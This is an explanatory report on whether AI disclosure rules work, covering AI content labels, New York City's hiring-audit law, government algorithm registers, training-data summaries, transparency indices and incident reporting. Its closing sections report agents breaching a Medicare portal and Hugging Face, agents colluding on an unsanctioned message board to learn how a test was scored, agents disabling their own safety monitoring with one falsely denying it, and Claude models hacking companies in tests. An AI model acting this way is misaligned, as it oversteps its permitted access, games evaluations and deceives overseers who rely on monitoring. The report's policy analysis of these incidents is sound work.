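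Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images that had circulated online. In their first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, while a label saying that someone had manipulated the image reduced it by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label saying that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. Labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post. The data come from late 2023, when people had seen fewer such images.

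Readers treat a label about who made something as evidence of whether it is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), labelling AI images made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with them. It also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, perhaps because they took the lack of a label as a sign of approval. Labelling would therefore help someone who spreads a false claim using a real photograph from the wrong year.

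News articles show a weaker version of the same pattern. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a representative sample of British adults to test the effect of an AI label on an article about a policy. Readers thought the article was less accurate when it was labelled, but they supported the policy just as much.

In an experiment described in The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible*, 433 people rated eight short science posts written with GPT-4. An AI label made accurate posts less credible and false ones more credible. The researchers suspect that some readers associate machines with objectivity. Eight posts are too few to show how common this effect is, and Wittenberg and colleagues found the opposite for false claims illustrated with images.

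### Notices that people do not read

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that lawmakers should largely abandon mandated disclosure. For a notice to work, lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it clearly, and people have to read it, understand it and use it well. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think at least one of these steps nearly always fails. Many notices are too long, and even short ones compete for attention with all the others that people receive. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked people shopping for software online and found that only one or two in every thousand opened the licence agreement.

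An AI label avoids the first problem, since nearly everyone in the chatbot experiment read and remembered it. It failed at a later step, because people had no use for what they had read. A restaurant's hygiene grade is just as short, but a C gives a diner a reason to eat elsewhere, whereas a reader can't judge from "AI-generated" whether the text is any good.

The second problem is likely to get worse, because if most text and images involve some AI, labels will appear almost everywhere and people may stop noticing them. Single-session experiments cannot measure this effect. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection is therefore stronger against labels on everything than against a rare, specific notice, such as one revealing that a chatbot has instructions to change your mind.

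### Choice, warning and the right to know

Whether AI notices fail depends on their purpose. They may be meant to warn people that they could be misled, to help people choose what to use, or to respect a right to know whom or what they are dealing with.

Most of the evidence is about whether these notices work as warnings. An AI label with no further detail does little to protect people from a persuasive argument or a flattering chatbot. It gives some protection against fake images, but it also makes some true claims less believable. A social media platform could test whether these effects last by randomly varying its labels for several months and then measuring what users believe.

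There is much less evidence on whether notices change people's choices. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot, so they could not see who would have refused to use it. Wittenberg and colleagues asked people what they would do with a post but did not observe what they did. A better test would offer people a real alternative, such as a human adviser with a similar waiting time, and count how many switch after seeing the notice. Companies in the EU can no longer leave out a required notice for a control group, but they could test a more detailed notice against the legal minimum. If there is no alternative, as when a benefits office has only a chatbot, the notice cannot inform a choice.

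A right to know does not depend on either result. Many people would object to discovering that a sympathetic correspondent was a machine, even if knowing earlier would not have changed their opinions. Experiments can show only where people would be mistaken without a notice. In the British experiment, hardly anyone needed to be told that the chatbot was AI, which supports the exception for obvious cases. Most readers of unlabelled policy arguments and health messages did not realise that AI was involved, so a right to know matters more in practice there. Surveys could show which uses of AI people want to hear about, but whether others owe them that information is a moral question.

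## Whether publication duties change employers and government agencies

Researchers who tested AI notices in experiments made sure that people saw one. A law that requires organisations to publish information cannot guarantee that people will see it, because some organisations will publish nothing and others will publish where few people look. The best-studied law of this kind is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and was the first anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software.

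### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's AI hiring law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties. Every year, the employer must hire an independent auditor to check whether the tool's results differ by sex, race or ethnicity. It must post a summary of the audit on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool, what the tool assesses and how to ask for an alternative. The employer can refuse an alternative unless another law requires one, for instance because of a disability (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024).

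Employers can keep using a tool no matter how badly it does in the audit, as long as they publish the result. The city hopes that applicants will avoid employers with poor results and that vendors will respond by making fairer tools, just as diners were expected to push restaurants to clean their kitchens. But applicants who see a poor result can't tell whether human recruiters would treat them any better, because no law requires employers to publish the same figures for human recruiters' decisions.

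### The impact ratio

Auditors report an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

In this invented example, an employer uses a tool to choose whom to interview for two jobs:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 (women) |
| Office job | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 (men) |
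| Both jobs together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

For the warehouse job, the tool selects 60% of men and 30% of women, so the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and does not appear in Local Law 144.

The bottom row of the table matters because the city lets auditors combine data from different jobs, and even from different employers that use the same tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how combined data can hide disparities in individual positions. It covers about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. Overall, the company's software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio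 of 0.90. But 10.6% of individual positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. The data end in December 2022, before the law took effect, so they show a weakness in the measure but not what the law achieved.

Some tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 out of 100 men and 50 out of 100 women do so, which gives a ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 4% ÷ 16% = 0.25. Before the law took effect, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) objected in *Local Law 144* that this measure can underestimate bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They work for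 Holistic AI, which audits tools under the law.

Missing data can also make the published ratios misleading. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 83% of them lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women and an unknown number of 50 people who did not give their sex. The published ratio for women would leave out those 50 people and be 45% ÷ 50% = 0.9. If all 50 were women, the tool would have selected between 45 and 95 of 150 women, and the ratio could be as low as 0.6.

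By this method, 70% of the published ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

A few audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the reports used it. At least one auditor made up the scores with a random number generator. Random scores are about equal across groups, so such an audit would find little bias in any tool.

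### 18 reports from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to look for the audits and notices as a job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Only 267 were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, and these accounted for 14 reports and 12 notices. The law allows employers to send notices directly to applicants, and the students would have missed these because they did not apply for any jobs.

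Nobody outside the companies can tell whether employers are disobeying the law on the scale these numbers suggest, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same software and have different duties. An employer that counts the software's score as 40% of its decision, and an interview and a written test as 30% each, needs an audit. An employer that gives all three equal weight doesn't need one. Applicants can't see which weights an employer uses.

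The 18 reports might therefore come from 18 of 20 covered employers, or from 18 of 300. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An employer without a report may not use such a tool, may have decided its tool is exempt, may not know about the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer elsewhere in the study published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool did not need one.

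Wright and colleagues suggest covering any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. That would remove the dispute over how much weight employers give the result, but outsiders would still need to know which employers use such software.

Employers also have a financial reason to keep a bad audit to themselves. A single violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit that uses the audit as evidence could cost much more. Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Some auditors said in interviews that many tools would fall below that threshold, and that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them.

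Employers do publish some bad results. In the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, so most ratios could still be above 0.8. The published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are, but nobody knows by how much.

### What the auditors saw

The interviews with auditors come from *Auditing Work*, for which Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) spoke to 17 people with experience of the new system. They conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition of a hiring tool until most companies considered their own tools exempt. The final definition covers only software in which a computer sets at least some of the weights. A formula with weights set by hand, like DUO's, would be exempt even if someone had chosen the weights to discriminate.

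The auditors also struggled to get data. The law puts the duty on employers, but most employers rent their tools from a vendor that holds the data and runs the model. An employer may therefore be unable to give its auditor access to either. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

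The people Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and some auditors who had published audits declined to take part. Auditors also have a commercial interest in a broader law, since it would bring them more clients. Their complaint about access is still easy to believe, because the law does not require vendors to cooperate.

### One problem or seventeen

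The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This approach is poorly suited to secret scoring, because applicants who never receive a notice have no reason to suspect that software rejected them.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that when the auditors tested the complaints system by calling the city's general helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one breach, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same material. They criticized the department for ignoring its own enforcement workbook and for not consulting the city's technology office.

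The second finding is worse for supporters of disclosure. Better instructions to staff can fix the helpline, but in the review the information was already public, and the body that can impose fines read it and missed most of the problems.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to train staff, route complaints properly and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law as of mid-2025, and it is unclear whether the department has fined anyone since. The department had other early priorities under the new mayor. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes executive orders from January that directed it to act against hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions.

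### Registers that agencies fill in themselves

Governments have also started to publish algorithm registers, and Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to do so. Amsterdam's entry on holiday lets is long but doesn't state how often the algorithm is right. Still, the Dutch students' lawyers could have learned from a register that DUO's risk profile existed.

Canada's federal government released its first AI register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries for *Bureaucratic Silences*. Each entry has fields for the system's purpose, users, developer, data and results. About 86% of the systems are for government employees rather than the public. Agencies often promise faster work or smaller backlogs in their entries, but they rarely explain how they train staff to use a system, what staff should do when they disagree with it, or how often it is wrong.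 Almost a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses.

One entry in the register describes software that the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The software draws on 28 government collections of personal information, more than any other system listed. But Das and colleagues found almost nothing about how officers treat a flag. Travellers would want to know whether it automatically leads to a search or is only one of many hints that officers consider.

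The register also has gaps. Only 42 of the Canadian government's more than 200 departments and agencies appear in it. Chinook, a tool that immigration officials use to process visa, study permit and work permit applications, is not listed by name, although critics have raised concerns about it for years. The government may have listed it under another name or decided that it does not count as AI. As with New York's hiring tools, an organisation can avoid a publication duty by deciding that the definition does not cover its software.

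Canada also requires federal agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results. Das and colleagues cite a separate count of 303 automated tools, of which only 4% had a public assessment. Some of those tools may not have needed one, but nobody can tell which from the register.

The register lets outsiders see patterns that no single agency would have reported. For instance, its entries show that Microsoft supplied 46 of the systems, which is useful information for anyone worried about the government's dependence on foreign companies. But Das and colleagues examined only what the entries contain, so their study cannot show whether the register has changed how any agency behaves.

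### New York's own agencies

New York City also requires its agencies to report the algorithmic tools they use. A city spokesman said the March 2026 report contained a record number of tools, which could mean that agencies are reporting more honestly or that they are using more AI.

The New York State Comptroller's office checked on New York City's progress in 2026, three years after an audit called the city's approach to AI "incomplete and ad hoc". According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and begun to assess the risks of its tools, but it still had no complete inventory of them. It relied on agencies to report their own tools, some risk assessments were voluntary, and the public had no formal way to raise concerns.

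Self-reporting works badly when an agency does not recognise its own software as an algorithmic tool, or has a reason to leave it out. The city could check the lists against its purchasing records, since agencies buy much of their software. It could also pick a few agencies at random each year and inspect what their staff use. If inspectors found 50 tools in those agencies and only 30 were on the list, the city could roughly estimate the share missing from other agencies' lists.

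New York may soon have an office to do this. The City Council passed laws in 2025 that require an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse the agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for complaints. The office was due by June 2026. By September the city had set aside money for six posts, Route Fifty reports, but had announced nothing more about the office's work.

### Whether anyone changed a system

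The clearest sign of change comes from one employer in the survey by Wright and colleagues, which said it had chosen not to use these tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. It went on using them elsewhere. The duty therefore seems to have led this employer to withdraw the tools from one city rather than improve them. Whether applicants gained depends on how fair its human recruiters are, which the employer did not have to measure.

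Another employer took down an audit that had shown impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It may have stopped using the tool or only stopped publishing its audit results. The employer did not reply when the researchers asked.

Wright and colleagues are more hopeful about what happens inside companies. They think the law is most likely to work by making employers measure their results and discuss whether they need the tools. This is plausible, since pollution reporting had a similar effect on some American executives. But outsiders are least able to see this kind of change.

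Published audits make it hard to tell whether tools become fairer over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Others gave no version number, so a better ratio could have come from a better tool, a different group of applicants or a different choice of data. Some employers and auditors had also replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so the old results were lost to anyone who had not saved a copy.

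Gerchick and colleagues recommend that laws like this one require employers to send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in one place. Each audit would identify the version of the tool and the dates of the data. Researchers could then follow a tool over time, but to judge whether the law changed what employers do, they would also need to know what would have happened without it.

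The best comparison would use employers that hire both in New York City and elsewhere. Suppose the average impact ratio for Black applicants rose from 0.78 to 0.86 in the city after July 2023, and from 0.78 to 0.84 in other cities. Most of the improvement would have happened anyway, and researchers could attribute at most about 0.02 to the law. But this would understate the law's effect if vendors improved their tools for all customers because of New York, since the law would then have raised ratios in other cities too. Researchers could check for that by comparing vendors with many clients in New York to vendors with few.

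Vendors already hold most of the data for such a study. Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its records and had no right to veto what they published. Similar records from 2023 onwards would cover the period that matters. But the researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, and they suggest that legislators consider making access compulsory. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, and that study would be a good opportunity to collect these records.

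For government systems, a register would need to keep old versions of each entry and give the date and reason whenever an agency changed or dropped a system. A reader of Amsterdam's entry can't tell whether public criticism contributed to the city's decision to stop using its holiday-let algorithm. Agencies could also record the complaints they received about each system and how they responded. If they rarely changed anything after a complaint, that would suggest that people were reading the register but couldn't influence the agencies.

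## Whether disclosure duties change AI developers

Most employers and agencies use software that somebody else built, so legislators have also begun to demand information from developers. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required companies that offer generative AI to post a summary of their training data online. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify three gaps between the aims of such laws and their results: the required information does not serve the law's stated goal, nobody ensures that companies provide it accurately, and publishing it does not change how companies behave.

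### What a summary of training data leaves out

A novelist may want to know whether a developer trained a model on her book. AB 2013 entitles her to know only whether the training data include any copyrighted material. To get her answer, she would have to be able to submit the book and receive a yes or no, which no current law requires. Shen and colleagues work out the least information that would serve each of several goals, including these:

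| Goal | Least information needed | Required by AB 2013? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a product that does not use personal data | Whether the data include personal information | Yes |
| Find out whether a developer used your work | A yes or no for that particular text | No |
| Check that the data represent the population | A large random sample, or all the data | No |
| Check that data workers got fair pay | Who they are and what they earned | No |

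Developers object that disclosing their data would be expensive and would expose trade secrets. Disclosure would also leave some problems unsolved. Flawed data do not always produce a biased model, because a developer can give more weight to the people the data underrepresent. And if courts decide that training on copyrighted books is fair use, the novelist could prove that a developer used her book and still have no claim.

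AB 2013 became vaguer and narrower as it moved through the legislature. Supporters argued that Californians needed to know about training data to choose between products, and the state's labour federation wanted workers to know about the data behind systems used to judge them. Lobbyists replied that revealing the data would hurt competition. Legislators then replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary", accepted rough ranges for their size, and limited the law to generative AI.

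The first summaries were similarly general. OpenAI listed broad categories, such as publicly available data and information from users. Google posted one short statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged in it that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some on how it acquires and processes data. Shen and colleagues think even this was not specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

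Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it would show competitors how to build xAI's models while telling consumers little of value. The claim about consumers matches the criticism by Shen and colleagues. The claim about competitors is hard to reconcile with the statements OpenAI and Google published, since a rival could learn very little from either.

### Nutrition labels without inspectors

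Supporters of data transparency often compare it to the nutrition labels that became widespread in the United States from 1973. Shen and colleagues use the same comparison as a warning. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later gave up random checks. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

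Under federal law, competitors can sue over a false label, but shoppers cannot. POM Wonderful won the right to sue Coca-Cola over a drink marketed as pomegranate juice, even though a federal agency had pursued POM over POM's own health claims. Competitors may therefore catch some false statements, but they choose whom to sue according to their own interests.

Training data are much harder to check than food. A laboratory can measure the vitamins in a carton of juice, but testing a model's output can mislead an investigator about what the model was trained on. A model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, and it can reproduce a passage that was not in its training data by piecing together fragments of other texts.

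AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it. California's attorney general would probably have to use the state's general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private citizens can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they cannot collect penalties.

Honest disclosure could cost a developer far more than a fine under AB 2013. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, mention that Anthropic settled a single copyright case for $1.5 billion. At $2,500 per violation, fines under AB 2013 would reach that sum only after 600,000 violations. A developer with something to hide may sensibly prefer to publish a vague summary or none at all.

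The European Union has gone further. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for summaries of the data used to train general-purpose models, and developers had to start posting these summaries on their websites that August. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. The common template also lets readers compare companies. Shen and colleagues consider the EU's enforcement much better, but doubt whether the template requires enough detail to be useful.

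### Whether developers would change their data

Even an accurate summary of training data gives consumers little power to pressure developers, because nearly all developers train their models on as much of the internet as they can get. If every model that writes good news articles was trained on copyrighted news, a reader who objects has no comparable model to switch to.

Companies can also comply with a disclosure rule without serving its purpose. After the United States made sesame a labelled allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because declaring too much was less risky for companies than declaring too little. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted material similarly protects the company from the charge of hiding something, but nobody can tell from it what Google did.

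Shen and colleagues want lawmakers to design disclosure rules for journalists, academics and campaign groups, who can interpret the disclosures for everyone else, as community groups did with American mortgage reports. Most of the evidence they cite that disclosure does not change conduct comes from other industries. AB 2013 had only just taken effect when they wrote, so they could judge the first summaries but not what developers did afterwards.

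### Three years of scoring developers

Developers might care more about a public ranking than about a $2,500 penalty. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton started in 2023, scores each company on 100 items and gives it a point for each one it discloses. The items include the energy used to train the company's main model and the risks the company considered. Two researchers score every item separately, and the company can then dispute the result.

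The researchers have scored six companies in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports and counted anything new in them. Each company released new information on 16.6 items on average. Some earned points by clarifying that they had not used human labour to create training data, without changing what they did.

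The fall in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. Four companies joined the index with low scores, including xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney with 14 points each. Among the nine companies that appear in both years, the average fell only from about 55 to 49. The researchers also made many of the 100 items stricter and left only nine unchanged.

Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024, but did not do so for its 2025 model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies submitting reports, among those the researchers contacted, fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that refused said this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

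The index influenced reporting. Some companies set up internal procedures to prepare for it, and discussions with the researchers in 2025 raised the average score by almost ten points. But its scores don't measure whether companies treated data workers better or made safer models, because it awards points for disclosing a practice regardless of whether the practice is good or bad.

The index also seems to have limited influence on the biggest developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that scores mostly depend on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than on industry-wide incentives. A law could supply such an incentive. The latest edition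 of the index appeared in December 2025, just before AB 2013 took effect, and gave OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at most three points each out of 34 for disclosing the resources behind their models. The next edition could show whether the law has raised those scores.

### Safety frameworks and incident reports

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, catastrophic risks are those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the law sets no particular standards for managing them. The state can fine a company for not following its framework, which gives the published promises some force. But because each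 company writes its own framework, the threat of fines also gives it a reason to promise little.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. FPF's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a privacy think tank, gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would cost the same company $300 million.

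New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets the same revenue threshold and also requires developers to publish safety frameworks, but shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that will also require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in any state. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, with further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

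*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies know most about their models, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. According to the report, the law is useful mainly as a source of evidence for later policies. Ten months after SB 53 took effect, the report described some basic matters as still undecided by California, such as how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also urged the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

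### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, gave these duties an early test:

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance | June | To the Australian government in September |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face, the website for sharing models | July | Publicly in July |
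| 19 cases of agents misbehaving | Mostly May and June | Publicly by 16 October |
| Agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring in two cases | Shortly before disclosure | Publicly on 20 October |

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) gives the total as 19. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports the delay in telling the Australian government.

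American law did not generally require any of these disclosures. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company may have no clear duty to reveal alarming behaviour it finds in testing unless the behaviour harms consumers, matters to investors or exposes personal data. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials decided even the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's threshold. The law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Its author, Scott Wiener, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto an earlier, broader bill.

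SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which is closer to what OpenAI described on 20 October. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. But the law covers such deception only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The public also can't yet tell whether OpenAI reported either case to the state. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that the Office of Emergency Services won't start publishing anonymised summaries of its reports until 2027.

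OpenAI notified EU authorities about Hugging Face. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

A shorter deadline would not have prevented the delay over Medicare, because SB 53's 15 days start when a company discovers an incident. A company that rarely searches its records can therefore report late without breaking the law. Reports also go to a California office, not to foreign governments. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning stricter rules for AI.

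Publicity seems to have made developers search harder for security incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face break-in, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. Anthropic, for example, reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during security tests. This is some of the best evidence that disclosure changes what developers do, although it comes from one dramatic case rather than a routine reporting duty.

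In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The company may have learned from the incident, but a law that also binds its rivals would put it at less of a disadvantage than taking precautions alone.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). He sued the company in November. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the break-in. Disclosure helped make the case possible, but the state is suing over the conduct itself.

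A lawsuit may also discourage other developers from reporting problems. GovAI proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. This could produce more reports, but if the protection is too broad, companies could avoid responsibility for serious failures by reporting them. GovAI also wants developers to report near misses and incidents during training and internal use. That would have covered the test that went wrong and led to the Hugging Face break-in, even though nobody was hurt.

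Laws limited to companies with over $500 million in revenue would miss many people who could release dangerous AI-powered software. Matias and Zhang cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that freely available models running on ordinary devices could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

### What an auditor can establish

To check what developers publish, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues, auditors need at least black-box access, which means they can put their own questions to a model and see its answers. More access lets them establish more:

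| What the auditor can examine | What this can help to establish |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | How it behaves, including in situations that have not yet come up |
| The probabilities behind the answers | Whether the model probably trained on a particular text |
| The training data | Whether the text is there, and whom the data represent |
| Company records and staff | What the company knew, when it knew, and whether it followed its own rules |

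Black-box tests reveal few trade secrets, and an auditor can run the same test on different models, or before a release. But the tests cannot show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test, in which the law decides who has to prove what. In an invented example, a rule allows a model to give dangerous instructions in at most 1% of cases, and an auditor tries 500 requests. A model exactly at the limit would fail five times on average, but luck could make the number higher or lower. If auditors accept a 5% risk of a wrong finding, the results mean:

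| Failures in 500 requests | If the auditor must prove a breach | If the developer must prove compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 to 9 | Pass | Fail |
| 10 or more | Fail | Fail |

A model with four failures passes or fails depending on who carries the burden of proof. More requests would narrow the uncertain range, but legislators would still have to decide who benefits from the remaining doubt. A law that requires only an "independent audit" does not settle this.

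Investigators needed records of what the agents did to learn what happened at Hugging Face, because questioning a finished model would not have revealed it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI agreed to this investigation voluntarily, and GovAI says the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered.

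Both companies have since given evaluators longer access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

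OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. An evaluator could therefore find a problem outside its scope and have no right to pursue it. Delays matter most just before a model's release, because a warning published afterwards comes too late to stop it.

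The comparison with bank examiners overstates these evaluators' power. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot end the arrangement. METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot fine it. Still, these evaluators can check claims that outsiders previously had to take on trust. The Illinois audits could make such access mandatory, if auditors get the records they need. In New York City, auditors of hiring tools often struggled to get data because the law did not require vendors to cooperate.

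### How to tell whether the duties reduce harm

A count of reported incidents is a poor measure of safety, because it rises when companies get better at finding and admitting problems. Auditors could correct for this by searching a developer's records independently. Suppose a developer reports 30 incidents in a year, and auditors find 20 themselves, 12 of which are among those 30. The developer reported 60% of the incidents the auditors found. If it reported the same share of all its incidents, there were roughly 50 in total.

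If the developer reports 45 incidents the next year, and 18 of the 20 that auditors find are among them, the estimate is again 50. Reports rose by half, but the number of incidents stayed the same. If agents did twice as much work in the second year, the number of incidents per unit of work halved. These estimates will be too low if some incidents are so well hidden that both the developer and the auditors miss them.

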